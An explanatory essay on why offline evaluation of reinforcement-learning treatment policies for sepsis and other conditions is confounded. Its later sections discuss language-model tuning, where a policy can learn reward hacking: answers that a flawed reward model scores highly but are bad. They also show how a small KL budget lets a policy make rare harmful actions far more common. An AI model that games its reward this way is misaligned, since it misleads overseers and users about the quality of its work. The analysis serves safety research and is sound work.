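Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for use on patients. They also objected, fairly, that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much smaller group of patients, and that one unusual patient proved little. That patient's own doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase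 in vasopressors, which suggests they had a reason that the data didn't show.

Komorowski and colleagues said that giving no drugs scored high because the estimate uses only patients who received none, and those patients were the healthiest. This is the same bias as in the worked example. They argued that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's own results, because a system biased in this way would mostly advise no treatment, but theirs advised more vasopressor than doctors gave.

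That argument shows that the AI Clinician was not simply a never-treat policy, but it doesn't show that the patients treated as it advised were as ill as the others. The policy in the example advised treatment for all 900 very ill patients, and the comparison was still badly biased.

The developers also limited the system to treatments that doctors had chosen fairly often. In 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the advised treatment. The limit is a sensible precaution against untested treatments, and it makes advice like that described by Gottesman and colleagues less likely. It doesn't remove confounding, because the few patients who received an uncommon treatment may have received it for an unusual reason.

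The reply revealed another weakness in the U-shaped curve. The AI Clinician paper had averaged each patient's dose differences over the whole period, so a dose above the advised amount could cancel out a later dose below it. A patient who received a litre of fluid more than advised and later a litre less would count as having followed the advice exactly. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that adding up the differences without letting them cancel "gives a different picture". The patients at the bottom of the original curve had therefore not necessarily received the advised treatment at any particular time.

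A class discussion summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 17* concluded, it seems rightly, that the AI Clinician paper had not established whether the policy's apparent advantage came from an effect on survival or from bias. The dispute did not settle that question either.

### Fewer deaths when doctors and the algorithm agreed on steroids

The same difficulty affects a later study of corticosteroids, anti-inflammatory drugs that doctors sometimes give to patients with sepsis. In *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on records from an Amsterdam hospital to choose one of five daily dose levels, including no dose. On test data, it matched the doctors' choices on 59% of days in intensive care. It advised withholding steroids on 62% of days, while doctors withheld them on 52%.

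The study reports mortality of 22.38% when the policy and the doctors agreed and 28.33% when they didn't. These are shares of days, not patients. A patient who spent 30 days in intensive care and then died there contributes 30 days to the mortality figures, and the policy and the doctors may have agreed on some of those days and disagreed on others. The 22.38% is therefore not the death rate among patients who consistently received the advised treatment.

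| Policy's advice | Mortality, concordant days | Mortality, discordant days |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold steroids | 25.85% | 32.22% |
| Give steroids | 33.02% | 34.27% |
| All days, as reported | 22.38% | 28.33% |

The table is also inconsistent. Every day falls into one of the first two rows, so the overall rate in each column should lie between the two rates above it, but in both columns it is lower than either. The rows may use different definitions, or there may be an error, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

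If the first two rows are roughly right, most of the apparent benefit comes from days when the policy advised withholding steroids. On those days, concordant patients received no steroids and discordant patients did. Bologheanu and colleagues note that doctors have historically reserved steroids for sicker patients who need more vasopressors. Confounding by indication would therefore lead to worse outcomes among the discordant patients even if the steroids did no harm.

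Most of the agreement between the policy and the doctors also comes from days without steroids. The policy advised steroids on 38% of days, and doctors chose the same treatment on 49% of those. Days when both chose steroids therefore account for about 19 of the 59 percentage points of agreement. The remaining 40 points, about two-thirds of the agreement, come from days when neither chose steroids.

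The figures for days when the policy advised steroids are weak evidence of a benefit, though they are more favourable to the policy than they first appear. Concordant patients received the drug on these days, so confounding by indication would tend to make them look worse, yet their mortality was 1.25 percentage points lower. That difference is small, however, and the discordant days include some on which doctors gave a different dose of steroids as well as those on which they gave none.

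Bologheanu and colleagues expected the link between severe illness and steroid use to bias their policy towards withholding the drug. They also could not identify patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support, because the database contained no clinical notes. This matters in a study of deaths because doctors may no longer have been trying to keep these patients alive. The AI Clinician's developers had tried to exclude such patients from their data.

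*Glucocorticoid therapy for sepsis in the AI era* (Liang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as though following the algorithm had reduced mortality. But no doctor in the study followed the algorithm, because they had all made their decisions years earlier. The study's researchers later checked which of those decisions matched its advice.

A newer policy also advises steroids less often than doctors gave them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained it on data from American patients who had all received steroids at some point. On the first day in intensive care, it advised steroids for 55% of patients in the main database, while 63% received them. In a second database, it advised them for 22%, while 47% received them.

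The two policies, from different hospitals, agree, which may mean that doctors are giving steroids to some patients who don't need them. But if doctors in both places gave steroids to patients who were sicker than their recorded measurements showed, both algorithms could have learned to avoid steroids for that reason alone. The second study would then have the same bias as the first, so its agreement wouldn't confirm the first one's advice.

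## Can statistical adjustment rescue evidence from past records?

Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences between patients, and only if doctors treated enough patients of each kind the way the policy advises. It also needs a lot of data, because a policy makes many decisions during a hospital stay, and doctors will have made all the same decisions for only a few patients.

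### Weighting the patients whose treatment matched

Importance sampling estimates how patients would have fared under a policy by giving every patient in the records a weight. Gottesman and colleagues give its basic form:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ

Here N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the outcome of patient n, and wₙ is that patient's weight. For each decision in the stay, the researcher divides the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors would choose it for a patient in the same recorded condition. The weight is the product of these ratios.

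Many treatment policies always give the same advice for the same condition. The policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment is therefore 1 or 0, and a single mismatch makes the patient's weight zero. Suppose a policy advises fluid in the first period, a vasopressor in the second and nothing in the third, and doctors make these choices 80%, 50% and 50% of the time. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are treated exactly as the policy advises, and each has a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5. If 30 of them die, the estimate is 30 × 5, or 150, deaths per 1,000 patients. The method ignores the other 800 patients, including those whose doctors departed from the advice only in the last period.

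Weighting removes the bias in the earlier example of 2,000 patients, where never giving a helpful drug seemed to be the best policy. Doctors withheld the drug from 10% of the severely ill and 90% of the mildly ill, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 10 if severely ill and 10/9 if mildly ill. Among the untreated, 50 severely ill and 45 mildly ill patients died, so the weighted number of deaths is 50 × 10 + 45 × 10/9 = 550, exactly how many would die if doctors adopted the policy. But if the records don't include severity, every untreated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimate falls to 190.

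Even when the records include severity, the method works only if some severely ill patients went untreated. Otherwise, there are no patients to give the large weights to. As in the evaluation of the AI Clinician, a policy of never treating anyone scored well in one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests because only low-risk patients counted toward its score.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues also found that, for the policy they had trained, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight. Those patients' stays lasted about 15 hours on average, compared with about 52 hours for all patients. Only 167 patients had any weight even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, which is as close to the doctors as a fixed policy can be.

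Few patients' treatment matches a policy throughout because each decision is another chance to differ. If doctors do what the policy advises 80% of the time at each step, only 5.5% of patients match it over 13 steps (0.8¹³). Short stays are overrepresented among the matches, so the estimate provides little information about patients with long, complicated illnesses.

Gottesman and colleagues call 25 and 167 effective sample sizes, but the usual measure, (Σw)²/Σw², is stricter. Here w is each patient's weight, and the result is the number of equally weighted patients that the weighted sample is equivalent to. If one of 25 patients has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.5, and the estimate depends mostly on whether that one patient survived.

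Extreme weights can produce impossible estimates. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, yet some of their estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N, but it introduces some bias. Gottesman and colleagues' policy seemed to do better than the doctors when they used a weighted method that included a model of outcomes, but this apparent advantage disappeared without the model.

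In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and found that the ranking of policies changed with the evaluation method and the definition of reward. In some cases, a policy that chose treatments at random scored higher than the trained ones.

### A policy can be easy to evaluate and still dangerous

The more closely a policy resembles doctors' decisions, the more patients there are whose treatment matched its recommendations, and the more precise the estimate becomes. This is a good reason to study modest changes to current practice first, as Gottesman and colleagues recommend. But resembling doctors' decisions does not by itself make the policy safe.

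Weighted importance sampling would miss the danger of the earlier policy that copies the doctors' proportions 99 times in 100 and otherwise orders a tenfold overdose. No doctor in the records ordered such an overdose, so over eighteen decisions every patient gets the same weight, 0.99¹⁸ or about 0.83. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels it out. The estimate therefore equals the doctors' own results, with the largest possible effective sample size, even though the policy would give about one patient in six an overdose.

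A careful analyst could notice that the average weight is 0.83 when it should be close to 1. The missing 0.17 is the share of the policy's runs that have no counterpart in the records. That would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show what happens in those runs.

### Using every decision with fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation, which *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) proposed, avoids throwing away patients after one mismatch. It trains a model to predict the total future reward if a patient in a certain condition receives a certain treatment now and the policy makes every later decision. In outline, the researcher:

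1. takes each recorded decision and adds the reward that followed it to the model's current estimate of what the policy would achieve from the patient's next condition;
2. trains the model to predict this sum from the patient's condition and treatment;
3. repeats both steps until the estimates settle;
4. averages the model's predictions for patients on arrival, assuming that each receives the policy's first treatment.

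In the three-period example, a patient whose doctor departed from the advice in the last period still provides information about the first two, so the method can learn from all 1,000 patients. But where doctors rarely gave the advised treatment, the method relies on the model's predictions, which may be wrong. It also cannot adjust for severity that was not recorded.

### The vasopressin study

The best case for the outcome claim is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS. Patients with septic shock first receive norepinephrine to raise their blood pressure, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers used reinforcement learning to produce a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. Their data covered 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. They trained the rule on 3,608 patients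 from California and tested it on other patients from the same hospitals and patients from three more datasets.

In those three datasets, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The rule also tended to start vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when the doctor's decision matched the rule's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to about 35% dying.

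The result from Kalimouttou and colleagues is much better evidence than a U-shaped curve of mortality against dose. They weighted patients by how likely their recorded treatment was, using a method closely related to importance sampling. Doctors also tend to give vasopressin to sicker patients, so confounding by indication should make the rule look worse in the hours when it advises starting the drug. The result was similar when the researchers included only patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin.

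They ran several other checks:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Hospital and ward features added, Pittsburgh data only | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Rule trained with less weight on distant rewards | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Rule trained with equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not significant |
| Decisions every two hours instead of every hour | Not significant |

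The rule also did better than three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Treatment that matched those simple rules was associated with higher mortality. However, *ABC'S of AI* argues that they were a weak comparison because they start vasopressin later than current guidance suggests. Better rules would have used a threshold of 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or started the drug six hours after the onset of shock.

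Two of the checks were negative controls, comparisons that should show no effect if the method is sound. In one, Kalimouttou and colleagues looked for a link between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. They found none, but this is weak reassurance. Severity of illness doesn't affect whether a patient dies in an odd or even hour, so the check would pass even if unrecorded severity had produced the main result.

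The other control replaced the rule with an arbitrary one, which started vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. Treatment that matched this rule was not associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This control is more informative because it shows that an arbitrary rule doesn't automatically look beneficial under this method, whereas a random policy did with the U-shaped curve. Still, patients who received vasopressin that early may have been unusually ill, which could have hidden a false benefit.

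The consistency across datasets makes chance an unlikely explanation. It does less to rule out confounding, because doctors in different hospitals may have the same unrecorded reasons for starting the drug early or late.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

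E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When the outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio is a rough substitute for the risk ratio. For the vasopressin study, √0.81 is 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted to put it above 1, which gives an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor that made patients 1.46 times as likely to receive the advised treatment and 1.46 times as likely to survive could produce the whole result, even after adjustment for everything on record. A factor with a weaker link to one would need a stronger link to the other. By the same formula, a hidden factor that made both about 1.27 times as likely would be enough to remove the result's statistical significance.

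One such factor could be the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control, since the study had no data on either. *ABC'S of AI* says the study also lacked data on antibiotics. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of more vigilant care. A team that watches its patients closely may start vasopressin sooner and also do many other things that keep them alive.

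*When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) discusses a later analysis of 1,409 patients from two of the same databases. Patients receiving 72 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute when they started vasopressin had nearly four times the odds of death of those receiving 9. After adjustment for this dose and for lactate, a marker of poor circulation, the time from the onset of shock to vasopressin had no significant link with death. This shows how much worse patients who start vasopressin late can look simply because they have deteriorated, though it doesn't refute the rule, which considers more than time.

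One other result is suspiciously large. Patients treated in line with the rule had less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis (odds ratio 0.47). Yet randomised trials of vasopressin had found little improvement in kidney function, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), a review by intensive-care clinicians. In the pooled trials cited by *ABC'S of AI*, the risk ratio for death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). That is consistent with a benefit, but the trials tested vasopressin itself, not this rule for starting it.

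Another problem is the reward, which gave one point for each hour of survival and took away 20 for death. The Bottom Line points out that, counting only those two terms, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours scored the same as one who died there after 44. The result also disappeared when the researchers changed the weights, but this doesn't directly contradict the original result because the new weights trained a different rule.

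Of the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctor chose vasopressin at some point, only 338 started it in the hour the rule had chosen. The study is a good reason to test earlier vasopressin on patients, but it doesn't establish that following the rule would save lives.

### A gain that depended on the definition of reward

A high E-value can also mislead. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies on data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose among six drug combinations, mostly to prevent further clots. The reward was based on patients' disability three months later. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the data, which made the method useless, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation.

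When the reward included a penalty for getting worse soon after the stroke, the policy appeared to beat doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from their condition on arrival, rewarded the policy only for doing better than that prediction, and adjusted the early penalty in a similar way. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). For disability after one year, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

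Rhee attributes the original gain to stroke severity that was already part of the reward. Patients who arrive with a severe stroke tend to be more disabled later, whatever drugs they receive. An E-value concerns factors missing from the records, so it can't detect a failure to adjust properly for one that was recorded.

In an exact evaluation, though, subtracting the predicted disability would not change the comparison between policies, because the same patients arrive whichever policy treats them and their predictions cancel out. The fall therefore suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity, even with detailed data on it. Part of the change could also come from differences in the policy learned under the new reward. When Rhee adjusted the disability score but not the early penalty, the estimate was −0.0065, so even its sign depended on how the reward was defined.

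The E-value of 18.37 isn't comparable with the 1.46 from the vasopressin study. Rhee calculated it by dividing the gain by its standard error and treating the result as the logarithm of a risk ratio. With this method, even a tiny gain can have a very large E-value if the estimate is precise. The gain here was about 6% of the smallest change in disability that Rhee counts as clinically important.

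Rhee estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit. Even allowing for that, the remaining gain isn't clinically meaningful. The findings come from one registry with well-standardised care, so they don't show that every reported gain has the same cause.

### Weighting that stops working after two decisions

If weighting has made a comparison fair, patients who received different treatments should, after weighting, have similar ages, blood pressures and other recorded measurements on average, as they would in a randomised trial. Statisticians call this covariate balance. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) tested for this balance on the usual sepsis problem, with 25 combinations of doses and up to 18 four-hour periods.

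On test patients, weighting improved the balance between groups for only the first two periods. After that, it generally made the groups less alike. When the researchers considered only fluid, which reduced the options from 25 to five, the improvement lasted four periods. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible treatment sequences. With 25 options, there are 15,625 sequences after three periods, so very few patients share any one of them.

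Two common ways of controlling extreme weights, capping them and rescaling them by their sum, made the balance falsely appear to hold for the whole stay. Spear and colleagues show that over long stays these methods make different patients' weights nearly equal, so the comparison goes back to what it was before weighting, with most of its original bias.

It is unclear whether the poor balance comes from missing factors, a bad model of the doctors' choices or an unreliable test. Whatever the cause, sepsis studies that rely on such weights haven't shown that their comparisons are fair. Even good balance wouldn't show this, because patients who match on every recorded measurement can still differ on one that nobody recorded.

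### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

Records contain little information about treatments that doctors rarely used, so anyone evaluating a policy that recommends them has to make an assumption about their effects. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures how much this assumption matters in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulation built from the Boston hospital records. The simulation has 713 patient conditions and 25 treatments. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations occurred more than 20 times in the records, and its designers had to make up the consequences of the rest.

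By default, it assumes that a rarely used treatment works about as well as the average of the common ones. It can instead assume that the patient dies. Under the first assumption, a policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78%, the same as the doctors. Under the second, the random policy's rate is 1%, and the doctors' rate drops to 42% because they also use rare treatments.

Alif and colleagues recommend reporting both figures as an interval. The assumption of death gives the lowest possible value. The default gives the highest, as long as rare treatments are no better than the common ones. One policy reliably beats another only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. Of the policy comparisons affected by rare treatments, 46.3% passed this test. Only 6.6% passed under the assumption that rare treatments might have any benefit at all, which raises the highest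 value.

A policy that uses only common treatments gets a single estimated value instead of an interval, so staying close to what doctors do also makes evaluation easier. That estimate can still be wrong. In a different simulation, where the truth was known, hiding whether patients had diabetes raised the share of wrong conclusions among the supposedly reliable comparisons from 7.5% to 43.7%.

### Bounds for a stated amount of hidden confounding

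A researcher who suspects that doctors had unrecorded reasons for choosing treatments can assume a limit on the influence of those reasons and calculate the best and worst results possible within that limit. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) expresses the limit as a number, Γ (gamma). Among patients with the same recorded condition, hidden factors may multiply or divide the odds of receiving a treatment by at most Γ, so a Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding. If half of these patients receive a drug and Γ is 2, each patient's chance of receiving it is between one-third and two-thirds.

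Suppose 1,000 patients look the same in the records. Half of them receive the treatment a policy advises, and 100 of those 500 die. Of the other 500, 120 die. Ordinary weighting gives each treated patient a weight of 2 and predicts 200 deaths if everyone received the treatment, compared with the 220 that occurred.

With Γ = 2, a treated patient's weight can be anything from 1.5 to 3, though the weights must still add up to 1,000. The policy's predicted death toll is 300 in the worst case, where all 100 patients who died have a weight of 3, and 150 in the best case, where they all have a weight of 1.5. The policy might therefore prevent 70 deaths or cause 80 more. Its apparent advantage is secure only if Γ is below 1.2, because at 1.2 the worst case reaches 220 deaths.

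These bounds widen quickly over several decisions because the uncertainties multiply. With three decisions like this one and Γ = 2, a weight that would ordinarily be 8 could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 27. With 13 such decisions, the largest possible weight is 8,192 times the smallest. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even slight confounding of each decision can therefore badly distort an evaluation.

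Researchers have obtained useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision. In their example, that decision is whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives. An undiagnosed heart condition might delay the diagnosis of sepsis and also make death more likely. After that decision, the team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. This assumption would be hard to defend for the vasopressin study, where doctors could have had an unrecorded reason for their decision in any hour.

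Kallus and Zhou allow hidden factors to influence every decision, but assume that earlier treatment does not change those factors. This assumption would usually hold for a patient's income, but it would not hold for unrecorded severity of illness in intensive care, which treatment is meant to change. They explain that without such an assumption, the bounds may have to be too wide to be useful.

### What the records cannot settle

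The true size of Γ cannot be calculated from the records. Two hospitals could have identical records, in which 365 of 1,000 patients who received a drug died, as did 95 of 1,000 who did not. In the first hospital, doctors chose at random who received the drug and the drug is deadly, so stopping its use would reduce deaths from 460 to 190. In the second, which is the hospital from the earlier example, doctors gave a helpful drug mostly to severely ill patients but nobody recorded severity. Stopping its use there would raise deaths to 550.

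A larger sample would make the figures more precise but would not reveal which hospital they came from. Gottesman and colleagues say that researchers need medical knowledge to judge whether the data include every important reason for treatment, but even a well-informed judgement can be wrong. To tell the two hospitals apart, researchers would need to know how the doctors chose whom to treat, or have something other than the doctors' judgement decide who receives the drug, as in a randomised trial.

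## Does forcing a policy to stay close to human behaviour keep it safe?

Developers can also penalise a policy during training for moving away from human behaviour. This makes some failures less likely, but the usual penalties still allow a policy to do something all the time that people almost never do.

### The penalty used in language models

Once a language model has learned to predict human text, developers often tune it by reinforcement learning, with a reward from a second model that predicts how people would rate each answer. Those predictions contain errors, so training can produce answers that score well but are bad, a failure called reward hacking. To limit it, developers keep a copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the quantity that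 training maximises:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The KL divergence is measured from the policy to the reference, the direction that would have revealed the overdosing policy described earlier.

As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, the best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to:

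reference probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model mistakenly scores one harmful answer 1.4 points above all the others. The odds of that answer rise by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. If the reference gave it once in a million times, the policy gives it more than half the time. *GARDO* (2025) points out that when a harmful and a harmless answer are equally likely under the reference, their relative odds under the policy depend only on the reward.

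### What a KL budget permits

Developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value, which then works like a budget. Suppose an event has probability p under the reference and probability a under the policy. Whatever else the policy does, its KL divergence over the whole run is at least:

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

If the event is certain under the policy, a is 1 and the minimum is ln(1/p). The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. For an event that people cause once in a million runs, the formula gives these costs:

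| How often the policy causes the event | Minimum KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Twice in a million runs | 0.0000004 |
| Once in 100 runs | 0.08 |
| Once in 10 runs | 1.06 |
| Every second run | 6.2 |
| Every run | 13.8 |

A budget of 0.08 nats is therefore enough to make the event ten thousand times as frequent. A budget small enough to guarantee that the policy at most doubles the human rate would leave the policy almost no room to improve on the reference.

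A large KL budget looks small when it is averaged over a long run. The KL divergence of a run is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so 13.8 nats spread over a 1,000-word answer is 0.0138 nats per word. That is about the divergence from raising one of two equally likely words from 50% to 58%. A developer who looked only at the average per word could miss a policy that used the whole budget at a single step.

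The reference policy also has to be safe. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training with automatic answer-checkers, shows that keeping a policy close to the reference limits how much its probability of reward hacking can differ from the reference's. Closeness therefore ensures a low probability only if the reference's probability is also low.

### How errors in the reward use up the budget

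Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty's effect depends on how large the reward's errors can get. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are not too rare, a policy can get an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference while being no more useful. Suppose the reference gives a certain answer once in a million times and the reward model overrates it by a million points. Giving that answer in 1% of runs adds about 10,000 points to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats.

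If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's real quality, weakening the KL penalty produces steadily better policies. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors. For one of them, a policy that gave the highest-scoring text they could find 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, and conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason tuning currently works.

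*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement to measure the effect of imperfect rewards. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the true score, given by the fixed model, rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. A stronger KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the true score at a given divergence.

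Some developers have dropped the penalty when training models that reason at length. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out because training moves these models far from their starting point anyway. It also rewards correct final answers instead of predicted ratings. In experiments in *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty learned faster at first, but its reasoning later got worse and it did worse on general tests. That is a good reason to keep the penalty, but it concerns the model's abilities more than its safety.

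Other developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), k rounds of these resets should lead to the same best policy as dividing the penalty weight β by k. A policy can therefore stay close to each reference and still end up far from the first. Yet in the paper's experiments, true reward was higher with resets than without them, so distance from the original model alone does not show how good a policy is.

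### Keeping to treatments that doctors gave

Offline reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each treatment from records, and their estimates can be far too high for treatments that doctors rarely gave. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest estimate will tend to pick one of these. Conservative Q-learning, a common remedy, lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the records. Other methods penalise the policy directly for differing from the demonstrators.

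In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) tested conservative Q-learning on 1.3 million visits by patients with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. The policy chose among 13 options, such as raising a dose or adding a drug. One safety rule was not to start patients over 70 on drugs called sulphonylureas.

| Policy | Matched the doctors | Stepped up treatment when blood sugar was above target | Obeyed the over-70s rule |
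|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | 98.1% |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1.5% | 97.5% | 93.1% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 62.5% | 37.8% | 98.7% |
| Conservative, with treatments rebalanced | 41.3% | 76.1% | 93.1% |

The conservative policy followed the rule more often than ordinary Q-learning, but it also copied the doctors' reluctance to step up treatment. Doctors had left treatment unchanged in 51.2% of visits where blood sugar was above target, perhaps partly because consultations were short. Rebalancing the training data so that common treatments no longer dominated made the policy step up treatment twice as often, but also break the over-70s rule about five times as often.

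Nambiar and colleagues also tried blocking treatments that broke a rule. With that filter, the rebalanced policy still stepped up treatment 68.5% of the time. For a danger that someone can write down, a direct rule protected better than staying close to the doctors' choices.

A looser constraint allows any action that the demonstrators sometimes took. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this lets a policy favour good actions that were rare in the records, whereas staying close to how often the demonstrators took each action can preserve their bad habits. But the looser constraint also lets a policy favour rare mistakes. In the earlier fluid example, doctors gave no fluid to 5 patients in 100, so a policy could withhold fluid from everyone and still satisfy the constraint.

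A policy can also stay close to the reference in each decision and still produce very different results. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, but patients' blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising the difference in the situations and actions that the policies reached, instead of only in their choices, worked better:

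| Training | True score (thousands, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions reached | −47.6 |

The chi-squared penalty resembles KL divergence but grows much faster when the policy does things the reference very rarely does. These scores are for the best penalty strength in each case, which developers normally can't identify because they don't know the true score. In a traffic simulation, however, a KL penalty on choices did improve on the reference.

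Even a penalty on the situations a policy reaches can suppress good behaviour along with bad if good behaviour differs greatly from the reference. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that often no penalty strength both prevented reward hacking and let the policy improve as much as it should.

### Choosing among the best human-like actions

A quantilizer limits how much likelier every action can become, not just the average divergence. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. Given the probabilities with which people would take each action, the quantilizer:

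1. ranks the actions by how useful it expects them to be;
2. keeps the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the human probability;
3. picks one of these at random, in proportion to the human probabilities.

Each action the quantilizer keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, and the others become impossible, so expected harm can rise by a factor of at most 1/q. With q = 0.01, a disaster that people cause in one in a million runs happens in at most one in ten thousand. This quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln(100), or 4.6 nats. An ordinary KL limit of the same size would allow the disaster in about 38% of runs.

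Taylor proved that quantilizers are the best strategy with this kind of limit on harm, but the limit depends on several assumptions:

- **Human actions rarely cause serious harm.** If people cause a disaster once in a thousand times, the limit at q = 0.01 is one in ten. *when to use quantilization* defends a version of this assumption on the grounds that people who specify a reward may forget some failures, but should not forget those they often commit themselves.
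- **The human probabilities are right.** If a model of people gives a one-in-a-million disaster a probability of one in ten thousand, the quantilizer can cause it once in a hundred times.
- **The choice covers the whole run.** Quantilizing three decisions separately with q = 0.01 can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by a million.
- **An action does the same harm whoever takes it.** A share sale that is harmless when one person makes it may cause a crash when thousands of copies of a program make it at once.

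The same limit restricts how useful a quantilizer can be. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests approximating one by sampling several human-like plans from a generative model and returning the best. A single sample is no more capable than a random person from the modelled group. Finding a plan that one person in a million would produce takes about a million samples, and with that many samples the limit no longer rules out a one-in-a-million disaster.

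*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. The developer states an acceptable risk and supplies a policy that already meets it. The method caps the ratio between the new policy's probability for any action and the safe policy's, then gradually loosens the cap. At each step it reweights the safe policy's records to estimate the new risk, adds an allowance for an unseen bad case, and stops before the total exceeds the acceptable risk. The guarantee also includes an error term that depends on how much a single record can change the chosen cap.

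In a test on designing molecule-like sequences, more than 80% of an uncontrolled policy's designs soon became unusable. Limiting the share of unusable designs to a level above 60% slightly improved the best design found, because the policy wasted fewer attempts. Such limits are much too loose when a failure would be catastrophic. The calculation counts a possible unseen bad case as at least one record, so certifying a risk of one in a million takes about a million records, even if none of them contains any harm.

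### When the reference is only a model of a person

In practice, the KL penalty keeps a policy close to a model that learned to predict people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the penalty unreliable for very capable policies. Training the model to give a reasonable probability to what people do doesn't ensure that it gives a negligible probability to everything they would never do. A policy can therefore stay close to a good model of a person and still do something that the person never would.

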